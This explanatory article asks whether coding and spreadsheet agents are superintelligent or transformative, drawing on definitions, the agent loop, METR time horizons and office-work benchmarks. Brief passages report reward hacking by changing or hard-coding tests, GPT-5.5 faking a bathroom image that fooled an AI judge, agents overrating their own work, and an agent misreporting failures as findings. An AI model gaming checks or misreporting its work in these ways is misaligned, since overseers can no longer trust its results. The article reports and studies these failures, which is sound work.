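# Are AI agents that automate coding and spreadsheets superintelligent? Capability and transformative impact as separate questions

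## What do "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" mean?

Philosophers and computer scientists defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything that takes thought. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The first term describes what a system can do and the second describes its effects, though writers on AI often use them together and sometimes interchangeably.

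The difference matters for a question many people now face at work, which is whether an AI program that writes a company's software and fills in its spreadsheets is superintelligent. Such a program can finish in minutes what takes a colleague an afternoon, and it can write in more programming languages than anyone at the company. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2026 that AI now writes close to 100% of the code at many companies and teams, but that these companies release software only moderately faster than before and the gain for users remains unclear. Neither the share of code written by AI nor the speed of releases measures how intelligent the program is. Official usage doesn't answer the question either, because a US order of September 2026 tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence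 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### Basic terms

*Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. The conditions matter because a program that solves a problem with ten hours and a search engine may fail with ten minutes and no search engine. *Impact* is what changes in the world because a system exists and people use it. Suppose a firm writes a program that can prepare any tax return without a mistake. If the tax office refuses machine-prepared returns, the program has almost no impact despite its capability. A spell checker can do very little, but it noticeably affects the world's writing because so many people use it.

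A *narrow* system is competent in one domain or a few, while a *general* system can take on many kinds of problems. Chess programs are the usual example of narrow systems. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recalled that people once expected a grandmaster-level computer to need a good deal of general intelligence, perhaps even a model of its opponent's thinking. Programmers instead built strong chess engines by running a special-purpose algorithm on fast processors. "It plays chess; it can do no other," Bostrom wrote of an engine of this kind. At that time Bostrom could describe essentially all the AI in use as narrow. The language models inside today's coding agents are broader, since the same model can also translate a letter or summarise a contract.

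*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. The term covers both breadth and level of skill, and people weigh the two differently. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that some people applied the term to Gato, a single AI model that could solve many different tasks. Most writers reserve it for systems with at least human-level general competence. The website also says that AI is unlikely to reach "human level" at a single point, because it will probably be vastly better than people at some important tasks before it matches them at all the others.

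An *agent* is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. When a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The word describes how a system works, regardless of how intelligent it is, so an agent that rarely reaches its goal is still an agent.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

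The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a very high standard, because the machine has to far outperform even the cleverest people at every intellectual activity.

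Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could then design one better still, and as the process continued, it would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

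The argument depends only on skill at designing machines, which is a small part of what the definition requires, so a system that was far better than people at building AI and mediocre at everything else might start the same process. AISafety.info calls a system *seed AI* if it is skilled enough at AI programming to begin improving itself all the way to superintelligence, and notes that such a system might not count as AGI at first. This is one reason why agents that write code attract more attention than, say, agents that book flights. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) reported that almost every discussion of AI safety they had come across in San Francisco and on technology blogs centres on such an explosion, though Smith doubts that it should.

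Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and expected the result to "transform society in an unimaginable way", according to a collection of quotations on the website organism.earth. The date was wrong. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not mention society, so the forecast of a transformed society also depends on assumptions about the world, for instance that the machine's owners put it to use and that slow factories, laws or habits do not hold it back. Good may well have been right to make those assumptions.

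Three decades later, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defined a superintelligence, the term still in use, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a system that excelled at calculation but had no grasp of people would not qualify. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do many things that no single person could, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The program in the office could likewise outdo every employee at a number of tasks and still fall well short of the definition.

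The definition people now usually quote is from Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this tentative, and it leaves a lot open. "Greatly" sets no margin. "Humans" could mean typical people or leading experts, whereas the 1997 version had specified the best brains. "Virtually all" is a little looser than Good's "all", and the definition doesn't specify which domains are of interest. Researchers have since proposed formal measures of intelligence that might make such a definition more exact. Bostrom deliberately left open how the system works and whether it has conscious experiences.

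By this definition, a chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays. But Bostrom allowed for *domain-specific* superintelligence, provided the speaker names the domain. An "engineering superintelligence", for instance, would vastly outperform the best human minds in engineering, though not necessarily in other fields. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, put Deep Blue and AlphaZero in this category. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess. Google's AlphaZero was somewhat less narrow, reaching superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

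Many such victories do not amount to superintelligence in the full sense. A table in Bostrom's book lists games in which computers had already overtaken people by 2014, including chess, checkers, backgammon, Othello and Scrabble. Different programs won at different games, and the checkers program could not play Scrabble. A coding agent is harder to classify because it is competent at many things besides code. If it vastly outperformed the best human programmers, it would be fair to call it superintelligent at programming. Calling it superintelligent without that qualification would be a much larger claim, which would need evidence from all the other domains.

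Dropping them also doesn't settle how much the system matters. Erler and Müller observe that domain-specific superintelligences alone could disrupt society and threaten the relevance of many occupations, including that of professional ethicists.

### Transformative AI

Some people thought about AI mainly in terms of its effects from early on. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon anticipated machines that could perform any human function in an organisation, and discussed them in purely economic terms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) describe this as an exception in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They think the more familiar terms imply that people should worry mostly about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general, even though a system could have very large effects without being either.

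The standard definition of "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that sets off a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Open Philanthropy framed the term this way because it had to choose which causes to fund, and one of its tests was how many people a development would affect and how deeply. In US policy, its staff had looked at changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought AI called for a larger scale, so he asked which developments in history had mattered most. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. This approach lets a funder leave aside whether a machine would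 be conscious or have emotions, since the answer might make no difference to the size of the change.

Karnofsky also wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities. One AI might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up all of science, but be poor at most other things. Another might make surveillance so cheap that the balance of power between states and citizens shifts. Either might transform the world without being a superintelligence or an AGI. Counting such cases also affected Karnofsky's forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, because it meant there were many routes to transformative AI, some of which did not require reproducing most of what a human brain does.

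Because the short definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer one. AI would count as transformative if it met at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
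- It was itself the main driver of the transition, as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry might be.

The description of jobs and wages is a test of capability. A system could pass it on the day its developers finished it, before anyone had lost or changed a job. If governments then banned the system, it would meet the long definition but not the short one. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but expected that anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one too. This mixture of capability and effects helps explain why sources classify the term differently. AISafety.info lists transformative AI among milestones of AI capability. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, contrasts it with superintelligence and AGI because those terms refer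 to capabilities and this one refers to effects. The short definition is the clearer guide, and under it nobody can establish that an AI is transformative by testing the AI alone.

Usage has loosened since. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that some writers call AI transformative if its effects match those of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve the word for more drastic effects. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress that it used the term for an extremely large change, larger than what people usually mean by transformative technologies or a "fourth industrial revolution".

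### A chess program and a steam engine

A modern chess engine shows how different the two terms are, because it is superintelligent in one domain but has transformed, at most, that domain. It plays far better than any human, which anyone can confirm from its games without knowing how many copies were sold or who bought them. Chess players prepare differently because of it, and spectators follow its evaluation of each position, but daily life outside chess went on much as before after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

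A steam engine has no cognitive abilities, yet steam engines helped drive the industrial revolution, which is one of Karnofsky's two yardsticks for a transformed world. An engineer who examined an early engine could have measured its power and coal consumption, but could not have inferred from it the factories, the railways or the growth of industrial cities. Those depended on what mine owners, manufacturers and governments did with steam engines over many decades.

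A program that writes software and fills in spreadsheets therefore raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether it is superintelligent. To find out, researchers have to test what it can do, in how many domains, and compared with which people. The second is how much the world changes because such programs exist and people use them. Answering that requires looking at firms, wages, prices and the pace of science.

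## What can coding and spreadsheet agents do today, and how do they work?

The same agents often both write software and fill in spreadsheets. Each consists of a language model, which reads and writes text, and an ordinary program, called a *scaffold* or *harness*, that turns some of that text into actions on a computer. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. OpenAI originally designed Codex for software developers, but its use has spread. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside that group.

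### The agent loop

The user gives a goal in everyday language, such as "make the failing test pass". The scaffold sends the model this goal and a list of tools, which usually let it read files, edit them and run commands. The model writes a plan, often just a few lines, and then requests a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a set format. This request is called a *tool call*. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result, such as a file's contents or an error message, to the text the model reads next. The model checks the result against the goal, revises its work or plan if something is wrong, and makes another tool call. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it runs out of time or money.

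An agent can use the same loop for tasks that don't involve code. For example, it can operate a graphical program by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. The agents in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* used drawing, video and office software this way.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and long tasks can exceed it. Scaffolds have usually dealt with this by having the model summarise its work so far, but if the summary leaves out why an earlier fix failed, the agent may try that fix again. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Astra can instead keep notes in Codex and search the earlier text. It can also ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

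The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work when they check it, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the finished files, compares them with the client's instructions and sends the work back until it finds no more problems or the budget runs out. This improved the results, but a critic that is also a language model can miss the same problems.

### A coding task: repairing a failing test

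Suppose a company's invoicing program has a bug. Programmers catch bugs with *tests*, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its answer with the correct one. One test checks that an invoice dated 31 January, with a month to pay, is due on 28 February. The code adds one to the month, produces the date 31 February and crashes.

An agent with the goal of fixing this might plan to reproduce the failure and then find its cause. It runs the tests, and the error message gives the file and line. It opens the file and finds that the code ignores the lengths of months. Its first edit moves every due date to the last day of the following month. The January test now passes, but an older test fails because an invoice of 10 May should fall due on 10 June. The agent revises the code to use the 28th only when the day doesn't exist in the following month. All the tests pass, and the agent reports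 that it has fixed the bug.

But an invoice dated 31 March will now fall due on 28 April instead of 30 April, so the customer has two fewer days to pay. Passing tests show only that the code is right in the cases they cover. No test covers April, so neither the agent nor a programmer who looks only at the test results will see any sign of the mistake.

An agent can also pass a test in cruder ways, by changing the test or by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, searches for it with software and by hand, and has several people review suspicious runs before it settles the scores, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Code that passes without reward hacking may still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study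 Shows* (2026) reported that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark based on problems in open-source software, because the code quality was poor or the changes broke a project's conventions.

### A spreadsheet task: building a financial model

Now suppose a bank is considering a loan to a bakery chain and wants a five-year forecast of the chain's cash. The agent receives three years of accounts, the draft loan agreement and a list of planned new shops. It plans separate sheets for inputs, sales, costs, debt and cash, then extracts the figures from the accounts and writes the formulas. To check its work, it compares past totals with the accounts, looks for cells that show errors and tests whether the balance sheet balances. The balance sheet is out by £40,000 because a loan repayment has the wrong sign, so the agent corrects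 the formula and delivers the file.

The forecast also needs a growth rate for sales at the existing shops. The agent used 12%, the average for the past three years. But most of that growth came from opening new shops, which the model adds separately. Sales at a typical existing shop grew by only 4% a year. The forecast therefore counts the expansion twice, and by the fifth year it overstates sales at the existing shops by about 45%. Automatic checks don't catch the error because all the formulas are correct and the balance sheet balances. Someone who knows the business might spot it quickly, but only if they look at that cell and ask where the 12% came from.

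Agents do make this kind of mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Astra set too low a limit on how much the models could write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It counted these failures correctly but wrongly presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities.

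### Why coding advanced first

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on a *verifiable task*, one whose result can be checked cheaply and reliably. Code is a good example because a computer can run the invoicing program's tests in seconds, thousands of times, and nobody has to be paid to check the answers. On the job, the agent can use the same kind of tests to check its own work, as it did when the May invoice came out wrong.

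The pattern of progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found signs that AI had begun to improve faster on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It noted that the companies had targeted these areas and that answers in them are easy to check automatically, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

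Only some spreadsheet work can be checked automatically. A developer could train an agent by checking whether its totals match the accounts or its formulas reproduce a known result. No such check exists for the bakeries' growth rate. The bank could wait five years and compare the forecast with actual sales, but the result would depend partly on luck and on events such as a recession, not just on how sensible the assumption was. An experienced analyst could grade the assumption today, but that costs far more than running a test, and a second analyst might disagree. So it would be reasonable to trust an agent more with the formulas of a financial model than with its inputs.

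### How long a task can agents finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of agent ability, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. The agent is typically several times faster than the expert when it succeeds, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 10 hours.

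To estimate a horizon, METR gives an agent a set of tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each one six times. It then fits a curve to the results. In one form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h, so an agent with a 10-hour horizon would be that reliable on tasks of two and a half hours. These are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

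The human times come mostly from professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success and counted an attempt as failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR averages only the times from successful attempts. Its contractors also had to learn each task from scratch, so METR compares them with a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

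Horizons have grown quickly. In 2019, GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds, and in early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours and 42 minutes in November 2025, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model before it. Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

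*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on November 20 and adds much longer tasks to the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months.

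The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. The early 2026 version of the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. Partly for this reason, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true horizon behind a 40-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

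Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, so they leave out much of what makes office work difficult. The November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

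### Coding benchmarks

Most coding benchmarks report the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves, and a single score is a poor guide to how well the model programs in general. In OpenAI's September 2026 figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, and 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 37.3% and 72.7%, so the gain was 20.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench but only 1.4 on DeepSWE. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly matched Astra on DeepSWE, with 73.8%, but scored only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench.

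Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of another benchmark, FrontierCode. OpenAI had instructed it to follow each project's conventions, avoid needless complexity and aim for code that maintainers could accept. Changes that passed on SWE-bench often fell short in these ways. All these comparisons are between AI models. Without programmers' scores on the same problems, we can't tell whether 74.1% is above or below what a good professional would achieve.

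### Tests on paid office work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals based each task on work they had produced. Other experts then compare the AI's version with the professional's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025, with work that graders judged as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of 220 tasks.

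On Excel files in those results, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% and GPT-5 had 36%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Both did worse on plain text. The site suggested that neat formatting may have swayed the graders, since files with a visual layout scored higher. This would matter a great deal for a financial model, where a tidy sheet can contain a wrong growth rate. Both models are more than a year old, so the percentages are mainly a starting point.

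Newer models have moved well beyond them, but the newer figures compare models only with each other. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks models by their work on GDPval tasks, much as chess ratings rank players. In November 2026 one version of Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1753, and an October version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was rated 1746, a difference well within the margin of error. Such ratings can indicate that two models are about equally good, but not how often either one matches an accountant.

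The Remote Labor Index tests AI on larger pieces of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and software, that represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work.

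When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety gave the agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the others, because it costs more to run. Its best work can look convincing at first. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, it produced a much better design than earlier models had, but the prongs that held the stone were crude on closer inspection.

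Time horizons don't predict how well agents do on these projects. Agents did about as well on projects that had taken a professional a long time as on short ones, because they couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. So the "work week" figure applies to METR's coding tasks, and doesn't mean that an agent can do any office task of that length.

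The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it accepted older models' work at the same overall rate as people did, then had it evaluate newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one of them, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the actual model was a misshapen block, but the judge couldn't use the software reliably enough to find out. This helps explain why office work is hard to turn into a training signal. Training agents against such a judge would probably teach them, in part, to produce convincing fakes.

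### From a high score to doing the job

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test, and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole professions. Before the agent starts, someone has already decided what the client wants and gathered the files. In a real job, the bank's analyst might first have to find out that the bakery's owner and the loan officer mean different things by "a new shop", and would still be there to update the forecast a year later. The analyst is also accountable if the loan goes bad. The benchmarks don't test for this, and when an agent does the work, its user takes on that responsibility.

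Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its staff's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a person would have to find and fix the remaining mistakes, and the unmet requirements may be the harder ones. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), again found that no model met the employee standard.

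OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on the work of the company's own researchers. In October 2026, working without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. So coding isn't uniformly easy for agents, even though programmers can test code.

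If agents succeed on a little under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work is probably around two or three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap at 80% reliability, where estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models. Naam extrapolated those estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the exact multiple is doubtful. Workplace figures can also understate what agents can do, because some requests are impossible. Still, a gap this large is good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of assignment that a manager can delegate without checking the work.

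Agents may do part of a job reliably long before they can do all of it. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, but its designers still make the more complicated graphics.

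## What would a system have to show to count as superintelligent?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly outperform humans in virtually all domains of interest, so doing part of a job well falls far short of it. To apply the definition, a tester has to decide which tasks to include, how large a lead the system needs and whom to compare it with. Many researchers also want to know whether the system can learn unfamiliar tasks and how much of its performance comes from human help.

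### Five criteria

*Breadth* is the range of tasks that a system does well. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, outperforms the world's top scientists at this task, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted in *Position* (2023). It can't do anything else, so it would fail on breadth even if its predictions were perfect. Breadth usually refers to cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but don't require them.

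*Margin* is the size of the system's lead over people. A system that worked at the level of a human expert in every field, but no higher, would match a doctor at medicine and be far better than the doctor at law, engineering and most other things. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but places it below the report's own standard. The system also fails Bostrom's definition if the tester compares it with the experts in each field, because it doesn't greatly exceed any of them.

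The *comparator* is the group of people a tester compares the system with. A chess program that plays like a good club player can beat nearly every adult, because most adults hardly play. It loses to any grandmaster, so it fails if the comparator is the best players. Researchers have chosen very different comparators. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores systems from 0% to 100% on how fully they match that person's range of abilities. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its written English against that of people fluent in English. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform the collective expertise of humanity. It adds that there is no single "human level",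 since people differ enormously at any kind of mental work.

*Learning* is the ability to pick up unfamiliar tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers had reworked it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmark scores measure skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using tasks written after the system was trained. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential to generality, since no developer can prepare a system for every possible use.

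*Independence* means that the system's performance is its own. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, lets a program send small jobs to human workers and collect their answers. Such a program seems to describe photographs, transcribe speech and judge whether a joke is funny. Morris and colleagues classify this arrangement as general but not as AI, because people do the thinking. Less obvious help counts too. If an expert breaks a problem into steps for the system and picks the best of its ten answers, some of the credit belongs to the expert.

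A system could be superintelligent even if it only answers questions or has to ask permission before it acts. For this reason, Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, and they note that a company might develop a very capable system and choose not to let it act alone. They also rate systems by capability rather than impact, so a successful demonstration is enough to qualify.

### Fast workers, many workers and better minds

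Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly in the way people are smarter than other animals.

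Suppose a computer runs an exact copy of an ordinary accountant's mind at 10,000 times normal speed. Bostrom estimated that a mind this fast could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The copy could fit forty years of study into about a day and a half. It probably meets Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence, because the accountant has a complete human intellect and can in principle learn whatever people learn. But there may be proofs the accountant would never find, even in a thousand years. The copy would have no lead over a talented mathematician on those problems, so a tester who required a large lead in every domain might reject it.

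By the same reasoning, a fast program with gaps in its abilities deserves less credit. If the agent that double-counted the bakery chain's new shops ran 10,000 times faster, its judgement would be no better, and it would only produce more forecasts with the same error.

A million copies of the accountant, all at normal speed, could audit a million small firms at once, since no audit has to wait for another. They would be much less impressive at writing one good novel, because the chapters depend on each other and the writers would have to agree on a plot. Bostrom expected collectives to do best on problems that split easily into parts. Today's large companies and research communities are already collectives, so by his standard the million accountants would have to vastly outperform them across many domains to count as superintelligent.

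Whether ordinary workers would qualify if they were very fast or very numerous therefore depends on how complete their abilities are and how much the chosen tasks benefit from extra time and more workers. Keep the Future Human combines speed and numbers with superhuman ability in its "bare baseline" for superintelligence, which is a large number of systems that each far surpass the top human experts, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

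### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter tried to define machine intelligence without reference to people at all. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the *agent*, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything the agent has seen and done so far.
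- μ is an *environment*, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are in the air and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The coin game would need smaller prizes to belong to it.
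- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.
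- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have observed. If the numbers so far are 2, 4, 6 and 8, most people expect 10. A complicated polynomial also fits and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. By giving more weight to simple environments, Legg and Hutter favour agents that predict simple patterns.

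The formula favors breadth because no single environment can contribute more than its own weight. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, a perfect chess player earns at most 2^(−1000) from chess, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. An agent that collects only a tenth of the possible reward in one 10-bit environment earns about 0.0001, which is far more. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a crude learning program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The crude program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

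Nobody can compute Υ for a real system, partly because E contains infinitely many environments, but more fundamentally because K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them. A short description of an environment therefore gives an upper limit on its complexity, but researchers usually can't prove that no shorter description exists.

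Legg and Hutter accept this because they meant to provide a definition rather than a test. They compare it with defining a random sequence as one without any regularity. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence as a score on particular benchmarks carries the same risk. In practice, a tester could generate environments at random, try the agent in each and weight the results by complexity. The original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a practical version.

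The measure also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess takes only a few bits to describe, and Deep Blue's score rises sharply. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of reference machine, which fixes the language, "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the tester used a simple machine, but acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution.

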